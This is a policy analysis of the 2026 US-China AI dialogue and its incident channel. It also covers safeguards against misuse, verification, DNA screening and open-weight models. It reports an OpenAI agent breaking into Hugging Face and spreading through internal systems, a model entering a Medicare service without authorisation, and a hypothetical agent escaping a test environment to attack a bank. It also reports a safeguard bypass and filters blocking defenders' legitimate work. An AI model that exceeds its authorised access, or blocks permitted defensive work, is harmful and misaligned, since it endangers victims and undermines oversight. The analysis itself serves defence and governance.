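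The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons was easy to make, because neither government is likely to want software to start a nuclear war. The announcement included no way to verify the promise, and a government could connect AI to its warning systems and still say that a human makes the final decision. The promise also doesn't limit misuse, because it is about the two governments' own weapons. It did show that the presidents could agree on a statement about AI while their governments were in a dispute over chips.

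The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the Geneva talks when it took office in January 2025. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, they were mainly trying to end a trade war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) leads with Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earth minerals and retaliation against American chipmakers. According to Beijing, Xi mentioned AI only as one of several promising areas for cooperation, alongside telephone fraud and infectious diseases.

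### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the agreement at that point.

Trump and Bessent confirmed parts of it on television, but they gave different impressions of how much the United States wanted. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about AI guardrails, meaning safety limits. He said it was "a little hard" to adopt them while the countries were competing, but added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

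Bessent's protocol is the closest any official has come to proposing a US-China agreement on misuse. But he was describing something the two governments would write later. Guo did not mention it, and it is not in either government's summary of the September agreements. On 21 September Bessent was still saying he hoped to start discussing such protocols.

Specialists in a forum for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, were unsure how much the new channels would achieve (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). They had some reason for doubt, since the two governments took four months to hold a first session. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Reuters' sources said in July that they expected the session to take place before Xi's visit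 to Washington in late September and to cover the dangers of frontier models and the tensions caused by the AI race.

### New York, 20 September

The first session took place in New York three days before that visit began, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who heads China's trade negotiations with the United States, led the Chinese side.

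That evening Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two countries to be more transparent with each other, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The first Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), reported that the two teams had discussed AI but did not describe the American proposal.

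The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's Chinese-language report *Bessent says China and US will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen*. He wanted both countries to reach a common understanding of the main risks, naming runaway agents and non-state actors, including those who carry out cyberattacks. He also said that OpenAI's managers, not "a group of agents", were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

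Within a week, Beijing confirmed the main points of Bessent's September announcements. On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesman said the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later the foreign ministry confirmed the incident channel.

The two teams were better matched than in Geneva, because senior economic officials led both. He Lifeng also outranks the diplomats who led the Chinese team in 2024, so he can more easily get several ministries to act. But neither he nor Bessent is an AI specialist, and trade negotiators are used to trading concessions. If the AI talks stay within the trade talks, Beijing could easily hold back cooperation against criminals to get a better deal on tariffs, much as it has used cooperation on drugs.

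The trade talks also run on short deadlines. During Xi's visit, the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months. The commerce ministry said it would handle follow-up work through the trade mechanism, so if the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could be left without regular meetings while the two sides are still working out the details.

### Washington, 23–25 September

The presidents approved the new arrangements during Xi's state visit. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another meeting in the autumn and a channel for incidents, but they described these somewhat differently.

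The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said it would next meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese government called the forum an AI dialogue and scheduled the next round for November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Either Beijing had not agreed to the new name, or it agreed and then disregarded the name as soon as Xi left.

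The name could affect what the two sides report. A government would probably call a runaway frontier model a "super intelligence incident", but it might hesitate to apply that label to a gang's attack on a bank using a cheap, year-old model. The Chinese wording, "AI-related incidents", covers both cases more naturally. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident were covered and what a notification would contain.

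Beijing's one-page statement gave few details, and the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, still saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents' friendship. Such an effort would be useful for AI, because a channel that works only while Trump and Xi get on well is likely to fail when the two countries need it most.

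When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, Guo said that China was willing to continue it but that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva.

### What Beijing wanted from the next round

The best public source on China's aims for the November session is an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very tight in September, so the two governments planned to discuss specific problems in November. This suggests that they agreed to create the channel before working out how to use it.

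Yuyuan Tantian's *What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?* lists three possible subjects:

- How to classify AI risks and grade their severity, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major risk".
- Which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.
- How to involve China fully in discussions of AI and give more countries a voice.

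The first subject is very close to what Bessent said he wanted. Both governments apparently thought they should start by agreeing on which risks worried them. That is sensible, because in Geneva they had used words like "misuse" to mean different things.

The second subject is more surprising, because China has often resisted rules that would make it answer a call. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the reporting system needs constraints and cannot remain a verbal agreement. The account does not formally speak for the government, so the government may have been using it to test an idea without committing to it.

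The article's examples of incidents are models that escape or get out of control. Criminal use of models is much less prominent, although Xi called for joint prevention of AI misuse during his visit. If the negotiators based their definition of an incident only on runaway models, it would not cover a gang that attacked a bank using a model that followed instructions.

### The part played by Track 2

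Experts from both countries were already discussing the dangers of AI before the September summit, through an informal network of dialogues at universities and think tanks (Ruwitch, 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*). The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years when the governments first met in Geneva, and it continued through the 28 months without official AI talks.

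This continuity is the dialogue's clearest contribution. When the governments became interested again in 2026, both had experts who knew their counterparts and had already argued about the same questions.

The official agenda also resembles what some participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue proposed. Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information without revealing sensitive details. In November Bessent expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing. But Scott Singer and others outside the dialogue had made similar suggestions, and the arrival of Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face gave officials plenty of reason to come up with the same ideas themselves. There is no public evidence that either government took a particular proposal from the dialogue.

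Yuyuan Tantian's article is a slightly better sign that experts reach official circles in China. The account spoke to leading participants in Track 2 talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, as well as the person involved in the negotiations. It concluded that cooperation looked more likely than a few months earlier.

McNerney suggested that California could build trust with China first, since the federal government might move slowly. As a state, California cannot sign a treaty with China, but its officials could explain how they decide which incidents developers must report, a problem the two national governments have yet to solve.

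### Shenzhen, 19 November

Relations over technology worsened in the week before the presidents met again in Shenzhen. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The same day a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported, but said the two governments were still in contact about the meeting.

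Trump and Xi met three days later. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they both thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Without a definition, the term could cover anything from a requirement to test every model for hacking ability to a general promise to be careful, so neither government has to change anything to comply.

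The next day Bessent described the more specific agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, telling CNBC that AI should not carry out "major military actions" by itself. This goes further than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but the word "major" leaves each military to decide which actions count.

The Chinese accounts include neither of these agreements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent may have been describing the same conversation in more detail. Beijing had confirmed his main claims in September, which is a reason to take this one seriously. But the remarks Xinhua reported are a recommendation and do not mention the military.

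Xinhua's fuller report in Chinese includes Trump's side of the conversation, in which he called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xi spoke of "artificial intelligence" in the same report, so the two presidents were still using different terms two months after the White House announced a shared one.

Neither president's public position did much to address misuse. On the day he spoke of guardrails, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. But human control addresses models that act on their own. It would not stop a gang from using a model to rob a bank, because the gang would control the model throughout.

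The two governments' actions differed less than their leaders' speeches, in which Xi sounded more favourable to limits than Trump. Washington's scheme for testing models before release was voluntary, in keeping with Trump's dislike of regulation. China's main guide to AI risks was not binding either, and Beijing had not stopped its companies from publishing the weights of powerful models.

Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He thought this was compatible with the agreement on military AI, and it may be. But he did not mention that Beijing could help make those models safer, even though he has been negotiating about misuse.

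### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether a November session took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result. After the New York talks, Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. On 10 November he said the presidents' meeting there would advance the new dialogue. A week later the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

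The explanation may be innocent. Bessent and He Lifeng were both in Shenzhen, so their teams could easily have talked about AI without issuing a statement. US officials may count the presidents' conversation as the promised meeting. Or the session may have been delayed by a few weeks, as diplomatic meetings often are.

Whether officials have met since September matters because the negotiators had left the details for November. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after a warning. If officials have not met, they have probably not settled these questions, and a Chinese official who learned of a serious attack tomorrow might not know whom in Washington to tell.

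Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the main unfinished business is tariff cuts and the trade truce. The presidents also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". The plan could give the AI dialogue a regular schedule, but neither government has said it will.

In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the next round should instead cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would address misuse much more directly than another statement about human control, especially for open-weight models.

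### Have the talks limited misuse?

The table shows how far the main ideas from the 2026 talks had got by early December. Only the first two appear as agreements in both governments' statements.

| Idea | American position | Chinese position | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed | Agreed | One acknowledged session |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | No announcement that it is running |
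| Common definition of serious risks | Bessent wants one | Apparently an aim for November | Nothing published |
| Sharing ways to test models | Bessent expects it | Not in the public summary | No known exchange |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent proposed a protocol | Xi called for joint prevention of misuse | No protocol published |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump says both leaders favour them | Not in the Chinese account | No definition |
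| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says both leaders agreed | Xi called for human control of AI in general | No published text |

The record is fairly good by the lowest standard of success, which is that the talks continue. They survived both the dispute over distillation and the new chip restrictions, whereas in 2022 Beijing suspended talks on several subjects because of a single visit to Taiwan. But relations between the two presidents were unusually warm throughout the autumn of 2026, so the dialogue has not yet faced anything like the Taiwan dispute. The two governments also have not announced a second session, which makes the record less reassuring.

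There is no good evidence that the talks have changed any safeguard. The American scheme for early access to new models came a month after the Beijing summit, but it was probably prompted more by Mythos. Bessent was already describing voluntary work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google when he announced that the two countries would talk. China's new risk framework followed one from the previous September, and DeepSeek commissioned its outside assessment without any known American involvement.

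Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest evidence that the talks had not yet affected the most important models. The company published the model's weights in November, after the two governments had agreed on the dialogue, and British testers found that it refused none of their hacking tasks. Moonshot had probably trained most of the model before the New York session, too early for the talks to change how it works. The talks could still have led Moonshot to delay publishing the weights, but there is no sign that they did. An American official who saw the test results would have good reason to think China less likely to guard its models, whatever the presidents said in Shenzhen.

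There is also no public case in which the talks stopped an attack. This is weaker evidence of failure, because governments often keep warnings secret and attacks that never happened are hard to count. But the two governments publicise successful cooperation on other crimes. In Shenzhen, Xi said their work on drugs and on telephone and online fraud had already produced good results, while on AI he said only that they should communicate more.

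The drug talks also give a rough idea of how long results might take. China brought more fentanyl precursors under control eight months after the joint working group first met. At the same pace, the AI talks that began in New York would produce a first rule change in May 2027. They may take longer, because the drug negotiators could start from an international list of chemicals, while the AI negotiators have no such list of dangerous abilities or of safeguards to require.

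## What could the two sides exchange, and could either check it?

The September agreements created a dialogue and an incident channel but did not specify what officials would tell each other. Chan suggests common guidelines on what models may help with, information about people who try to misuse them, and emergency channels. Bessent wants the two sides to compare ways of testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Michael O'Hanlon also proposes screening people who want to make DNA.

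| Proposal | What each side hands over | How it limits misuse | What the rival could gain | Can the other side see compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common safeguards | A list of requests that models should refuse | Criminals gain less by switching models | Very little | Mostly, by testing released models |
| Information on malicious users | Prompts, patterns of behaviour, perhaps names | Companies recognise the same criminals sooner | Knowledge of how companies catch people | No, because nobody can see what a government leaves out |
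| Ways to test models | Procedures, possibly test questions | Developers find dangerous abilities before release | Better ways to measure and build those abilities | Partly |
| Screening of DNA orders | Rules for checking orders and customers | Attackers find it harder to buy materials | Little, if the lists cover only well-known dangers | Partly, by placing test orders |
| Incident warnings | Facts about an attack or a runaway model | Victims respond sooner and are less likely to blame the wrong party | Knowledge of failures and weak points | Only if the incident comes out anyway |

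### Common safeguards

Chan's guidelines would name high-risk uses and restrict models' answers about hacking, chemistry and biology, so that criminals would gain less by switching to models with weaker safeguards. One rule might bar public models from writing working attacks on bank software for unvetted users. Either government could check this by opening an ordinary account and asking the model for such an attack.

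The result depends on how many requests the tester sends. If a model complies with one malicious request in ten, a tester who sends 30, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, has only a 4% chance of seeing them all refused ($0.9^{30}$). If the model complies with one in a hundred, that chance is 74%, and the tester needs about 300 requests to bring it down to 5%. So a small test can expose a developer that ignores the rule, but it can't show that a gang that keeps trying would fail. Testers would also have to keep their wording secret, because a developer could train its model to refuse only the requests in the test.

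A rival would learn very little from such a list. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine four risks of working with a rival on AI safety: the work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They consider shared protocols (written rules and good practice) one of the two easier areas, because such rules mostly record what both sides already know. The other is research on verification.

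They also warn that countries sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. A ban on open weights, for example, would favour American ones. Bucknall and colleagues think rules are easier to agree on if they specify outcomes, such as that a model must not help bank robbers, and let each developer decide how to achieve them.

### Information on malicious users

Chan's list of what to share about malicious users includes their prompts, the model's answers, their patterns of behaviour, their likely aims and the people who may be involved. Some of this is much less sensitive than the rest. For example, a dozen prompts that a gang used to get past a model's refusals would help developers in both countries fix the same weakness, even if every name were removed.

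Police need names, and the fraud and drug cases offer a precedent for sharing them. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that work against telephone and online fraud could go deeper. But Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing also worries about political security. An American official who received a Chinese list of "malicious users" would therefore have to ask whether it included dissidents. The two sides could reduce this problem by exchanging names only in hacking or weapons cases, and only with evidence.

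Each government can check the tips it receives, as the United States did with Brezhnev's warning about South Africa, but it can't know which ones the other kept back. That is less of a problem here than in arms control, because one good tip is useful even if the other side is hiding ten more.

### Ways to test models

Bessent has been most specific about testing. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation.

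They have good reasons. A study of how AI could attack a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Testers who want to know the most a model can do also use techniques that improve its performance. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build this instruction into their products.

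These objections apply mostly to sharing the contents of tests. Without revealing any test questions, the two governments could discuss how to keep them out of training data. Both can already download Inspect, the British AISI's software for running tests.

American work on nuclear risks shows how testers can share a method without sharing nuclear secrets. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. It then worked with Anthropic on filters for dangerous nuclear questions, and other American developers are learning the method through an industry body.

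Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subjects for an early technical exchange, since neither country wants others to have such weapons. But Singer would share fewer results in biology than in any other field. Both can be right if officials explain their methods but not their results.

Secrecy is an additional obstacle to agreeing on tests for hacking ability. President Trump's June 2026 order created a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models need government review. American officials therefore can't tell Chinese officials where the threshold is, and the two sides could agree to test for "dangerous" hacking ability but mean quite different things by "dangerous".

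### Orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy pieces of DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If Chinese and American suppliers applied the same rules, an attacker turned away by suppliers in one country could not simply order from the other.

Unlike model safeguards, DNA screening works whatever model the attacker used, because a gang that has removed the refusals from a downloaded model still needs the DNA.

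To check compliance, each government could ask ordinary customers to order harmless DNA sequences that both had agreed to treat as dangerous. A supplier that shipped them would fail the test. This would not catch every gap, because an attacker could split an order between suppliers, go to a third country or make the DNA on a laboratory machine. O'Hanlon finds the idea promising but doubts that such measures are enough while the major powers are using technology against each other.

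### An agent in a Shanghai bank

Suppose an agent running on an American company's closed model gets into the systems of a bank in Shanghai. The bank may notice strange activity, or the company may notice that an agent has left its test environment. The company has better evidence because it has a record of the agent's instructions, while the bank can see only what the agent did.

Bessent has described a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. Washington should therefore warn Beijing about an incident involving an American model, but only if it is "serious", which neither government has publicly defined. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. A definition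 based on damage might not cover that case, but one based on unauthorised entry to an important system would.

The company then has to tell someone in Washington, who has to tell someone in Beijing, who has to reach the bank. This could take a long time. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that nobody told the Australian government until September, even though Australia is an American ally.

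A short first message could state which system was affected, when the agent got in, which internet addresses it was using, whether the company could still stop it, and whom to call. Details of the flaw that let the agent in are harder to share. The Shanghai bank needs them to keep others out, but American banks might have the same flaw, and Washington would probably want to warn those banks first, even if only by a few hours.

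Chinese officials must then decide whether this was an accident, a crime or an American attack. The best evidence is who gave the agent its instructions. The company's records might show that it was the company's own test team, or a customer who paid with a stolen card. But those records are in the United States, so Chinese officials have to decide how much to trust what the US government tells them.

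Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 25% chance that the incident was an attack and a 75% chance that it was an accident. They expect Washington to report 80% of accidents promptly and to falsely report 20% of attacks as accidents. If Washington promptly reports an accident, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls to about 8%. If it says nothing, their estimate rises to 57%. If they expect Washington to report attacks as accidents just as often as it reports real accidents, they learn nothing from a report and their estimate stays at 25%.

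Once a warning channel is reliable, silence is alarming, even if the only reason for it is that a company hasn't told its own government. Domestic reporting rules therefore matter more than the hotline's technology.

American and Chinese experts warned in September that a military cyber operation by an AI system could leave a government only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They proposed, among other measures, human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. A bank is a less sensitive target than a nuclear command network, but finding the culprit takes just as long. Five days passed between Hugging Face's public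 disclosure of its July break-in and OpenAI's admission that its model was responsible. Each side would therefore have to send a first warning while much was still unknown, and both would have to accept later corrections.

| Question | What the governments have said | What they have left unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | A "serious" incident, according to Bessent | The threshold, and whether crimes count |
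| Who sends it? | The government whose country's model is involved, according to Bessent | Which agency, and who answers |
| How soon? | Swiftly, according to Bessent | Any deadline |
| What does it contain? | Nothing in public | All of it |
| How can the receiver tell an accident or crime from an attack? | Nothing in public | Which records the sender must show |
| What happens next? | Nothing in public | What each side must do, and what it should avoid doing |

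According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that these gaps are dangerous. Without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Bessent's description also assumes that a government can find out what its country's models are doing. If a gang downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and used it against a bank in New York, neither Moonshot nor Beijing would have any record of it. The United States would have to send the first message, asking China about the attack. A channel used only to report misuse of one's own models would therefore be useless against most gangs. The 1971 nuclear agreement allowed each government to ask for information, and Chan likewise wants a channel through which the two sides can work out where an attack came from.

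### Inspections and secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promise, but that the same information can help a rival attack it. If catching cheating requires more monitoring than a country can safely allow, the two sides can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one.

Weaker punishments require more intrusive inspections. In the prisoner's dilemma with $g=10$, a country gains 5 by cheating, so the chance of being caught, $q$, times the punishment, $F$, has to be at least 5 to deter cheating. Suppose that every ten percentage points of $q$ expose secrets worth 1. If $F$ is 50, inspectors need to catch only 10% of cheating, which exposes secrets worth 1. If $F$ is 10, they need to catch half of it, which exposes secrets worth 5, and that is all a country gains when both sides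 use safeguards.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this is worse for some technologies. They argue that it depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is built into the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes much else when the technology is everywhere. AI presents both problems, because a model that finds flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief, and banks, hospitals and armies may all use the same one.

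Their distinction concerns weapons, but it also helps with misuse. Few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot how to assemble a smallpox virus, so negotiators could write a fairly clear common rule against helping. The governments have more recent experience of AI hacking, but a common rule on hacking should be harder to write and check, because thousands of people have a good reason to ask how to exploit a flaw in banking software.

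The trade-off is much milder for models already on sale, because a Chinese tester can find out whether Claude refuses a request without entering an American data centre or learning how Anthropic trained it. The trade-off is severe for things outsiders can't test, such as how well a company monitors its customers' accounts, what it left out of the training data, and what its unreleased models can do.

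### What verification research can check

Most technical work on verifying AI agreements is about computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Its methods would identify which models, data and code a data centre had used, so that inspectors could test them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three tasks: finding the computers used for AI, confirming that a known group of computers isn't training a large model, and confirming that reported test results are genuine.

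The first two tasks would be very useful for an agreement to slow down AI. But the two sides would learn almost nothing from them, or from counting data centres, about whether models refuse to help criminals.

The third task is closer to what a misuse agreement needs. If Moonshot promised to test each model for hacking ability before release, the US government would want to know that the results were real and came from the model Moonshot released. Identifying models inside data centres could also help, since a company might pass a test with one version and serve customers another. In principle, inspectors could confirm that the company still ran the approved model with the approved filter.

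Bucknall and colleagues describe early research on the related problem of confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. Such methods could eventually help check a promise to leave dangerous virology out of training data, though somebody would still have to search the dataset, and developers guard their data closely. If rivals built these tools together, one might hide a backdoor that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

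Even perfect verification would not show that a rule worked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a limit on a model's score in a risk test. Inspectors might confirm the score beyond doubt, but the model could still help criminals in ways the test didn't cover.

### Promises about open weights

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a promise about how it will behave after release is worth little. Chinese models now make up 41% of Hugging Face downloads (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*), so this problem affects a large share of the models people run themselves.

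Open weights make promises easier to check because foreign testers can download the whole model, test it as often as they like and try to remove its safeguards. But finding a failure after release is too late, so a useful promise has to take effect before then.

The two governments could agree that before a developer publishes a model, outside testers will try to remove its safeguards, and the developer will report how much time and computing power this took. If a specialist can remove the safeguards in an afternoon, they offer little protection, and the decision to publish depends on what the model can do without them. Each side could repeat the test on the published model to check whether the developer reported honestly.

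Advance notice would be a smaller step. The 1971 agreement required notice of some missile launches but did not prevent them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after the model came out, but AISI's results did not appear until December, when anyone could already download it. If Chinese developers gave a month's notice and shared the results of hacking tests, banks everywhere could use the time to fix their software. The developers would lose very little, because they could go ahead as planned. The risk is that attackers would also learn from an early report which capabilities to wait for.

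MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that raising open weights in the wrong way could wreck the talks, because Beijing would see pressure to restrict its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. The request would also be inconsistent, because the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish open models and says these models have "geostrategic value". They would rather the two sides work together on making open models safer, which is an unsolved technical problem.

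### The Hugging Face break-in

The case for common safeguards assumes that refusals mostly hinder attackers. In July 2026 they hindered the victim.

An AI agent broke into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset, which ran the agent's code on one of the company's machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. It took many thousands of actions from short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

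The security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to understand what had happened. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

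The agent had come from OpenAI, an American company that had switched off restrictions for its own test. Other restrictions stopped the people who were cleaning up after the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the incident as a sign of what models can do when someone removes the safeguards.

Supporters of open models drew broad conclusions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Delangue repeated the story to the UN Security Council in September.

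Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business is built on open models. His company, Hugging Face, is more careful in its written account. It says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. Forlini also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face mentions using it only for the analysis afterwards.

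The incident is strong evidence against crude filters and weaker evidence against safeguards in general. In CAISI's tests that same month, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose. A model can evidently refuse some criminals and still analyze an attack log for defenders. Common guidelines should therefore cover what defenders may do as well as what models must refuse, and developers could approve banks' security teams in advance so that filters don't block them during an attack.

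That solution is much harder to apply across the border. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's programme for securing software against Mythos had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July but included no Chinese institutions, and that the company's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A bank in Shanghai could easily conclude that it needs strong open-weight models because no American company will approve it for access. This gives Beijing a defensive reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep such models available.

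### Who could deliver?

Even a well-designed promise needs an agency that can carry it out. Asia Society finds that expertise and authority are separated within both governments, much as Xiao described them being separated between companies and states. CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models, but it can't block a release, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. Its position is also insecure. In April the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations temporarily, though it published its report on GLM-5.2 in July.

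Bessent has the president's authority to negotiate, but his department has little experience with AI and his staff is small. The NSA has plenty of technical skill, but a spy agency is an awkward partner for a first exchange with China.

The US government has some power over releases, as it showed in June. After reports of a way around the hacking safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable. So the government can act quickly when a closed model's safeguards fail, but export orders are imprecise, and this one cut off honest customers too.

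China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but it can't assess a model or give orders to the agencies that regulate AI. The country's counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate any joint work.

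China, unlike the United States, requires developers to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer a chatbot or similar service to the public. It could add tests for hacking and biology to this process without creating a new agency. However, the regulator's main concern has been political content, and its head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. China would also have to extend the process from public services to the publication of model weights, or it would miss the models that matter most.

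Asia Society thinks any agreement also needs a way to get advice from the companies' own experts. But these experts work for competing companies and would hear a good deal about their rivals' problems. Officials could ask each country's companies for advice separately and exchange only the conclusions.

Neither government controls developers in third countries. Zheng Lefeng would start with a bilateral understanding on the most dangerous uses and then extend it through regional forums and the United Nations. But the existing groups are divided. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 without China. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, has 29 countries but no major Western democracies, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). An American-Chinese list of requests that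 AI models should refuse would have to go through both groups to reach most of the world's developers.

### An exchange or a verified agreement?

MacCarthy and Schonander think technical experts from both sides should meet regularly instead of the two governments negotiating. The experts would explain how their side tests for a short list of dangers and how it responds to them, and each country would then act for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander compare this to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither president made human control depend on the other's promise. They would keep export controls, access to American models and restrictions on open weights out of the talks, and postpone any red lines until the two sides trust each other more.

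Others want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

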